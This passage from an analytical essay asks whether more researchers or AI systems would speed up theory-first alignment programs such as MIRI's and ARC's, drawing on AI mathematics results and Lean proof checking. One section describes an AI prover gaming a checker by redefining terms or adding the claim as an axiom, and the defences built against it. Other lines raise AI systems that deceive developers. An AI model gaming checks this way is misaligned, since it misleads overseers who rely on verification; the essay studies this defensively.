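| Iterative alignment, 2025 | Over 500 | Unknown | Headcount is a rough outside estimate |

Even if ARC had had ten theorists throughout its first five years, they would have done only about 50 person-years of work. Iterative alignment research uses at least ten times that in a single year.

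### Two models of a larger group

If you double a factory's workers, machines and land, it can at least double its output by making more of the same things. Doubling the inputs to research may not double progress, because a second copy of the same paper adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

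Economists usually describe research with an idea production function. Its simplest form is

pace = c × L^λ,

where L is the amount of research labor, c is a constant and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the pace, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Fuller versions add a term for how much harder new ideas are to find as a field advances.

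Another model divides a project into serial steps and steps that people can share out. If s is the serial share and a group has N times the original labor, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If half the work in a ten-month project has to be done in sequence, ten times the labor shortens it to 5.5 months, making it about 1.8 times as fast. If s is the fraction of the work that has to be done in sequence, no amount of labor can make a project more than 1/s times as fast, so this one can go at most twice as fast.

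| Labor | Speedup if λ = 0.5 | Speedup if s = 0.5 | Speedup if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

With both values at 0.5, the models give nearly the same result for a group that grows from 10 people to 40, but their results differ by a factor of five if it grows to 1,000.

Trammell objects that the idea production function has no ceiling. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. He proposes that the useful amount of research effort is the smaller of the labor available and the labor that existing methods of dividing and recombining work can absorb. Better methods raise this limit. In theory-first research, a precise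 question may also raise it. For example, ARC's work became easier to divide after ARC set out to beat random sampling.

Nobody has measured λ or s for alignment theory, so the values above are only illustrations. Trammell writes that the question of how well research divides "has barely been studied". A value is also hard to estimate from the history of other sciences. When a growing field slows down, its members may be duplicating each other's work or may have run out of easy problems, and the slowdown alone doesn't show which.

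MIRI's accounts are ambiguous in the same way. Its yearly spending rose from $1.8 million in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020, and its total pay rose by about the same factor, a little over four. If λ were 0.5 and labor grew in proportion to pay, MIRI should have made progress about twice as fast. Instead, its main new project of those years largely failed. But salaries had risen, the project was different and perhaps harder, and most of the results were private. The comparison therefore can't give a value for λ, though it shows that a much larger budget was not enough for the project to succeed.

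### Soares on serial time

Soares has argued that alignment research lacks serial time more than it lacks people. In his hypothetical example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are separate five-year jobs, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are four jobs that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

With these numbers, 40 researchers would finish in 25 years if four of them took the long jobs and the other 36 each did five of the short ones in a row. A group of 4,000 would take just as long. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of short jobs.

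Soares thinks theory belongs mostly to the long jobs, where a fifth person would add nothing. His numbers therefore don't necessarily imply that the three programs should have grown, even though they probably had fewer than 40 researchers. His rule of thumb is that work close to observing existing systems is easy to divide, while work that needs the right concepts is not. He doubts anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without some researcher withdrawing for several years to rebuild the ideas.

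He thinks that, in the worst case, a field needs a new generation of researchers who learn the flawed concepts well enough to see what is wrong with them while still young enough to invent replacements. If alignment needs three such rounds, thousands of people who join in the last five years before AGI can't complete them.

The history of logical induction partly fits this picture, since Garrabrant's central insight built on almost three years of earlier attempts. But he and Demski worked nearly alone at first, so progress may have been slow because too few people were working on the problem. Taylor's help on the day of the insight shows that a colleague can save time at the right moment, but it isn't enough evidence to estimate how much time ten more colleagues would have saved.

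### Four premises of the case for more people

The argument that more thinking labor would speed up these programs depends on four premises:

1. Researchers can split the open problems among themselves.
2. Newcomers bring ideas that the existing researchers would not have had.
3. Someone can recognize good work when it appears.
4. The program is already asking the right questions.

ARC's plan shows how far researchers can split such problems. Michael Winer of ARC divides it into five parts, which differ greatly in how easily outsiders could take them on:

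- Estimators for new kinds of network are "extremely parallelizable", so ARC could hand them out to academics.
- Work on the structure that networks acquire in training has no fully understood example yet, so there is little to hand out.
- Work on real-world data currently takes too much background for outsiders. Winer thinks ARC could carve out separate pieces with some effort.
- Hardly anyone is working on what behavior to reward. The person doing it would have to understand both ARC's methods and alignment more broadly, and few people do.
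- Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't have a precise conjecture that someone could try to prove.

More people would therefore speed up the part where ARC has already had some success. They would help less with the other parts, at least two of which, structure and the choice of what to reward, have to work for the plan to succeed. Even the estimators are not completely separate jobs. Winer says that ARC still learns important lessons from each new one, and that technical progress has clarified the overall plan, which has led to more technical progress. Ten academics working at once would get those lessons later in their work than ten working in turn, unless someone kept collecting and sharing them.

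OpenAI supports the premise about newcomers, arguing that independent teams should be funded because they test different assumptions and can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas outside any one organization's plans. Variety among researchers may matter more than their number. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Logical induction likewise drew on both Demski's earlier algorithm and Garrabrant's own.

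But newcomers often begin with ideas that others have already had, as most entrants did in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge. They also take up the time of the people they are meant to help. MATS, which places new researchers with experienced ones, says in *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* that each scholar at ARC gets a mentor who helps choose the projects. ARC says in its job posting that it expects to keep a third to a half of the researchers who visit for one to three months, so it has to try out two or three for each one it hires.

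A group of five can do this for only a few people at once. ARC paused hiring theorists in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of that year. Matolcsi had trouble describing ARC's full plan, which suggests that some newcomers also take a long time to become useful after they pass the trial.

Good work is easiest to recognize when it consists of proofs. Yudkowsky has defended MIRI's choice of formal problems on this ground. He compared it to looking under a street light because the light is better there, and said MIRI wanted to train people where sharp criteria could convince even a beginner that an answer was wrong. Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher behind infra-Bayesianism, replied that looking under the street light had helped define several problems, but that their solutions were not there.

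Very few people can judge whether a correct proof is relevant. A reader of their exchange asked Yudkowsky for his opinion of infra-Bayesianism because hardly anyone seemed able to evaluate Kosoy's claims for it, and the theory had received little discussion as a result. If judging results is a tenth of the work, and only the same few people can do it, one result at a time, then s is at least 0.1 and the program can go at most ten times as fast, however many people produce results.

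The last premise, about asking the right questions, is the most doubtful. Kosoy thinks MIRI relied too much on logic and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data. If she is right, doubling the number of people on the same agenda would have produced more theorems about the wrong kind of agent. The MIRI employee who defended the agent foundations work also thought smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than large ones, and that a project is unlikely to succeed unless someone owns it and has a clear vision for it.

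More people could also look for better questions, and Kosoy thinks this kind of search works better than it appears to. She says scientists try all sorts of things, partly out of curiosity, and it becomes clear only later which models were right. This is an argument for funding several independent groups with different assumptions rather than enlarging one. She granted that there may not be enough time for this approach.

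### What earlier theories suggest

Kosoy also answered Yudkowsky's pessimism by pointing out that mathematicians in the last century repeatedly turned a vague concept into an exact theory with hardly any data. Her examples include Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's definition of computation, Shannon's information theory, game theory, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor. She regards a theory of rational agents as a continuation of this work, since several of these theories already describe part of what an agent does.

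The formal definition of computation is an example of such a success. In the early 1930s mathematicians had only an informal idea of what it means to calculate something by following fixed rules. Turing defined it as whatever a simple machine can do by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Church defined it with a system for manipulating formulas that looks completely different. The two definitions cover exactly the same functions, which helped convince mathematicians that both had captured the informal idea.

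These examples suggest the task is possible, but they are weaker evidence for hiring many people to do it. One or two people usually wrote down the central definition, and large research communities formed afterward to work out its consequences. The list also omits failed attempts, so it can't show how often this kind of work succeeds. Turing and Shannon didn't need to finish before a particular technology arrived. Kosoy acknowledged that avoiding the risks of AI has no full precedent, even if the theory of agents does.

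The case of computation also qualifies Trammell's point about repeated work. A second definition of computation was valuable evidence because it was reached by a different route from Turing's. The same may be true of natural latents and Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which have similar aims and methods. Where nobody can test a definition by experiment, paying two groups to work separately on the same concept might be less wasteful than the idea production function implies.

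### Whether compute or money was the limit

A lack of compute does not appear to have held up any of the three programs so far. MIRI's theorems on tiling, cooperation and logical induction needed no compute. The 432-weight network that ARC cannot explain would take up less than two kilobytes at the usual four bytes per weight. MATS asks applicants who want to work with ARC for only basic engineering experience, "such as running experiments on small neural nets." Wentworth spent most of his time waiting for ideas rather than for experiments to run.

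Researchers who set out to make progress on paper report having enough compute partly because they pick problems that need little of it. With more compute, they might have done different research, such as comparing the abstractions in many large image networks, and found out sooner whether they were asking the right questions. ARC will also need far more compute if it ever tries to explain a large language model during training.

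Ordinary programming has more clearly been in short supply. For example, extra people could make ARC's inefficient programs for random networks run faster without first solving any conceptual problem.

MIRI had enough money to hire many more theorists, but its leaders had no technical plan they believed in. According to ProPublica, it received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, the year after Soares announced that its main project had largely failed. It ended 2021 with net assets of $29.6 million, enough for more than four years of spending at that year's rate. At the end of 2024, six months after the agent foundations team left, it still had $15.2 million.

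The researchers who left did lack money, and a modest amount would have immediately bought them research time. ARC's early funding was also modest compared with MIRI's reserves. In November 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million for ARC over two years.

### Three cases and no control group

Nobody ran a second MIRI with fifty theorists, so any claim about what a larger group would have achieved is a guess. There are also only three cases, and they aren't independent. Christiano worked on the FairBot paper before he founded ARC. *Natural abstractions* includes a paper by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four others among its outputs, and MIRI's *Team* page still lists Eisenstat as a researcher. The programs share habits and assumptions as well as people, so a weakness common to all three might come from this one community rather than from theoretical research in general.

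The researchers also chose problems that were likely to take a long time. MIRI preferred topics that hardly anyone else was studying, and ARC rejects any method that fails in even one coherent case. A group working on easier problems might look much more productive with the same number of people. The slow progress is therefore only weak evidence that more researchers would not have helped, just as the small size of the groups is only weak evidence that they would have.

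Even a record of many programs might not settle the question, because people and money tend to go where work already looks promising, so the same early promise could explain both a program's size and its success. As a cleaner experiment, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and comparing their progress. This could show at what group size extra agents start to repeat one another's work. But because the experimenter supplies the problem, it would not show whether a larger group is quicker to notice that it is working on the wrong one.

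## What AI systems add to theoretical alignment work

A theory group can run a hundred copies of an AI system at once and stop them when one succeeds, whereas it would have to find and train human researchers and pay them for years. Whether this speeds up a theory-first program depends on what the program needs, which may be a proof of a claim already stated, a conjecture worth trying to prove, or a definition that captures the idea its researchers care about.

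### Proving a claim that someone has stated

The best controlled evidence comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five AI models on 68 conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help, and had to write its proof in a form that a computer could check. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

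With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more problems. One, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction brought it down to about 22 percent of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists, because for any fraction, however small, there is a large n and a set of n numbers whose largest is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

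The repeated attempts also provide a little data on how much parallel workers duplicate each other's work, which nobody has measured for human alignment theorists. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that six disproofs of one conjecture contain three distinct arguments, and that four proofs of another also contain three. The two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture seem to be essentially the same. Repetition achieved nothing on most problems, as all 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, which is within the range ARC offers one researcher for a year.

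Alignment theorists would more often need a short proof of an intermediate claim than the answer to a famous question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof that tests something closer to this need. Contributors supply problems from their own research that they have already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees graded the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one answer received a passing grade. Current systems can therefore often prove what a specialist needs, at least when a short proof exists.

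The largest collection of AI proofs is much harder to judge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

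Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a computer-checked proof.

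About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection have a checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem the model is bad at.

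### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the checked proofs use Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical claims and proofs. Checking a proof takes three steps:

1. Someone writes the claim in Lean, using definitions from its mathematical library or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as a program.
3. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps.

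Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. This makes Lean well suited to checking proofs from AI systems, which can produce plausible arguments much faster than people can read them.

An AI system whose only goal is to get a proof accepted might still cheat. Suppose the claim is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The system could redefine "prime" to mean any whole number above zero, which makes the claim trivial, or it could add the claim itself as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a stricter checker, Comparator. It checks that the claim and every definition the claim depends on match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in an isolated environment. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation, and that the original claim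 means what its author intended.

Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing it for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. This may be less of a problem for some alignment theory. MIRI's early theorems use well-known logic, and a computer has already checked a proof that programs like FairBot cooperate.

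A checked proof also may not help anyone understand the result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) comes with a written proof and a Lean proof. According to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the 166-page written proof was correct, but one of them, James Maynard of Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

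A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the proof in the paper does not match the one in the Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studies the paper to learn why the result holds may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

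Alignment theorists usually need to understand a proof, whereas the answer to a famous yes-or-no question is valuable even if nobody understands the proof. For example, the theorems about logical inductors don't apply to any trained network, so engineers can use that work only by adapting its ideas, which requires understanding the argument.

### Choosing a definition

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition is the right one. This matters even in pure mathematics. Erdős's problem 741, for example, involves the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As you count higher, this share may settle at one value or keep rising and falling. If it keeps fluctuating, mathematicians can use the upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, or the lower density, the lowest such level.

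Erdős didn't specify which kind of density he meant in one part of the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved that part for sets whose density converges and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density remains open. All three versions are legitimate mathematics, and no proof can show which one he meant.

In alignment, choosing the wrong formal statement can make a theorem worthless. The first version of ARC's matching sampling principle, for example, had a loophole that let the explanation contain the answer. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so a Lean version would have had to omit the requirement that the explanation be mechanistic, and Lean would have accepted a proof that used the loophole. ARC's researchers saw the loophole because they knew what they wanted to use the explanation for.

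A proof like that could still be useful, because a suspiciously easy proof is a sign that the definition is too weak. Much of the progress on the shutdown problem came from working out what a formula permits, such as an agent that presses its own button. AI systems may be good at finding such consequences, since two of the five conjectures Astra settled were false. With their help, a theorist could reject a bad definition in an afternoon instead of a month.

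A better AI prover would help less with ARC's informal work on eliciting latent knowledge. An AI system could suggest counterexamples to a strategy, but people would have to judge whether each one made sense. It also wouldn't replace the definition that failed or provide a way to judge a replacement. A better prover does not remove this difficulty, which Soares and Fallenstein raised in 2014.

### Finding a question worth asking

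Someone has to choose a problem before an AI system can solve it. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures from hundreds of open ones, and they were already interesting because Erdős had chosen to pose them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

AI systems may be able to propose questions too. Some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, but OpenAI did not reply when asked, so this remains a guess. Even if they are right, Buzzard's reaction to the papers in his field suggests that people would still have to separate the interesting questions from the rest.

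It is also hard to tell how new an AI system's ideas are. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Such solutions can still be valuable, because much good mathematics combines known ideas, but they are weaker evidence that a model could supply a concept that a field needs and nobody has published.

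Nobody has yet made precise, for example, Wentworth's question of whether diagrams of boxes joined by lines are a natural format for high-level descriptions. In the discussion of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a reader suggested that people use such diagrams only because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. For instance, a computer can reproduce methanol's freezing point of −98°C by simulating the molecules, but nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need a vast number of arrows.

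If the reader is right, such diagrams are popular more because of how people think than because of how the world works, and Wentworth would be trying to prove the wrong thing. Another reader thought that a textbook could explain the freezing point with simple rules if it aimed for less precision, perhaps showing why it is −98°C and not −108°C. An AI system could help by checking which of thousands of systems have simple descriptions. Someone would first have to decide what counts as a simple description, which is close to Wentworth's original question.

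The history of logical induction gives a rough idea of how much time an AI system limited to proofs could save. The project took about 39 months, including one day for the core proof and six months of cleaning up the theory. If a machine had done the proof and cleanup instantly, the project would still have taken about 33 months, so it would have been only 1.2 times as fast. The saving might be larger, because a system that could quickly show why each early attempt failed might have led Garrabrant to the right question sooner.

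### Why conceptual work is hard to evaluate

Developers can improve an AI system at a task if they can tell good work from bad. They can train on the judgments directly or use them to compare different versions of the system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, the main question is whether some precise measure improved.
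- In "normal science", people can use experiments or mathematical checks, though they also need judgment to interpret the results.
- In conceptual research, neither is available when people need the verdict, so they can only think and argue about the work.

Carlsmith classifies research by the tests available for it, not by how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under this classification because people could test its predictions. Carlsmith does count ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge and MIRI's paper on logical induction as conceptual research.

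A single research program can include work that can be scored, mathematics and conceptual questions. Anyone can score ARC's estimators for random networks by comparing their errors with those of random sampling. The proof that these errors shrink as networks get wider is mathematics. Whether the same kind of estimate would reveal that a model is deceiving its developers is a conceptual question, at least until ARC can explain a model capable of deception.

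Proofs do not remove the difficulty of evaluating theoretical alignment work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes in a footnote that the main contribution of formal alignment work is often the formalization itself, and that formal methods can't check whether a formalization is adequate. Another footnote quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people in the effective altruism movement had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano, and still couldn't work out who was right even though both men were honest. He expected the claims of an AI system that might be lying to be even harder to judge.

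Even honest AI systems could mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which people misjudge in systematic ways. AI research on these tasks would contain errors that nobody notices. Even correct results could mislead if someone combined them into an overconfident assessment that a system is safe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that alignment may have few tasks where researchers can safely learn from the outcome. If people rely on a false theory to control a very capable system, they may not get a second chance.

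Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. An AI system would only have to work as well as the best human experts, which is a more modest goal than recognizing every truth. He also thinks experiments can improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether readers who missed them at first can find them with AI help. They could also leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

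Tests with planted mistakes would measure how well people detect bad arguments. They would be less useful for finding a missing definition, since nobody can compare a proposed definition with the right one before the right one exists. A test with held-back results could address this more directly. Developers could train a model only on text from before logical induction was published in September 2016, ask it for a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, and see whether it produced anything as good. This would be expensive, and a success would only show that AI can reach a concept people already recognize as good. It would still be more direct evidence of what AI can add to alignment theory than solved Erdős problems are.

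Another reply to Carlsmith is that every science needs conceptual thinking, so companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at it. This is plausible for ideas that eventually lead to an experiment or a working product, and some of ARC's ideas have already become testable. Companies have less reason to improve at judging ideas that will never be tested. A developer who rewards an AI only for insights that people can verify also can't easily find out what the AI overlooks.

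### What the theorists do with AI

ARC already uses AI extensively for its technical work and wants to automate that work as quickly as possible. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that an automation lead would build better tools, organize how researchers use AI, and secure access to models and compute. ARC's research problem is unusually well suited to automation because an AI system can propose an estimator, write the code, and measure the error without waiting for a person to judge the result.

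Christiano is much less confident about conceptual research. He worries that AI work of this kind may remain "slop", optimized to look good in the short term, just when people most need new ideas. People might not understand an AI system's solution to an unfamiliar problem quickly enough to trust it. He also expects even very competent AI systems to have trouble dividing up work when time is short. He therefore expects AI to help less with ambitious projects that people haven't already made systematic.

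Wentworth and Lorell expect human understanding to remain the limiting factor and plan to stay focused on foundations until very late. Unlike ARC, they have no measure that they could give an AI system as a target, which may explain much of the difference in approach. Neither group has published measurements of how much AI speeds up its work, and theorists have an interest in believing that their judgment will remain necessary. Wentworth and Lorell stated their view at the end of 2025, before most of the striking AI results in mathematics.

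Those results have changed what to expect of AI as a prover, but the theorists worried about whether people could judge the output, and that worry has become more pressing. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo was overwhelmed just reading the list of abstracts for the 722 manuscripts, which is about 40 pages long. Thousands of specialists can share such reading in mathematics, but ARC has five full-time researchers.
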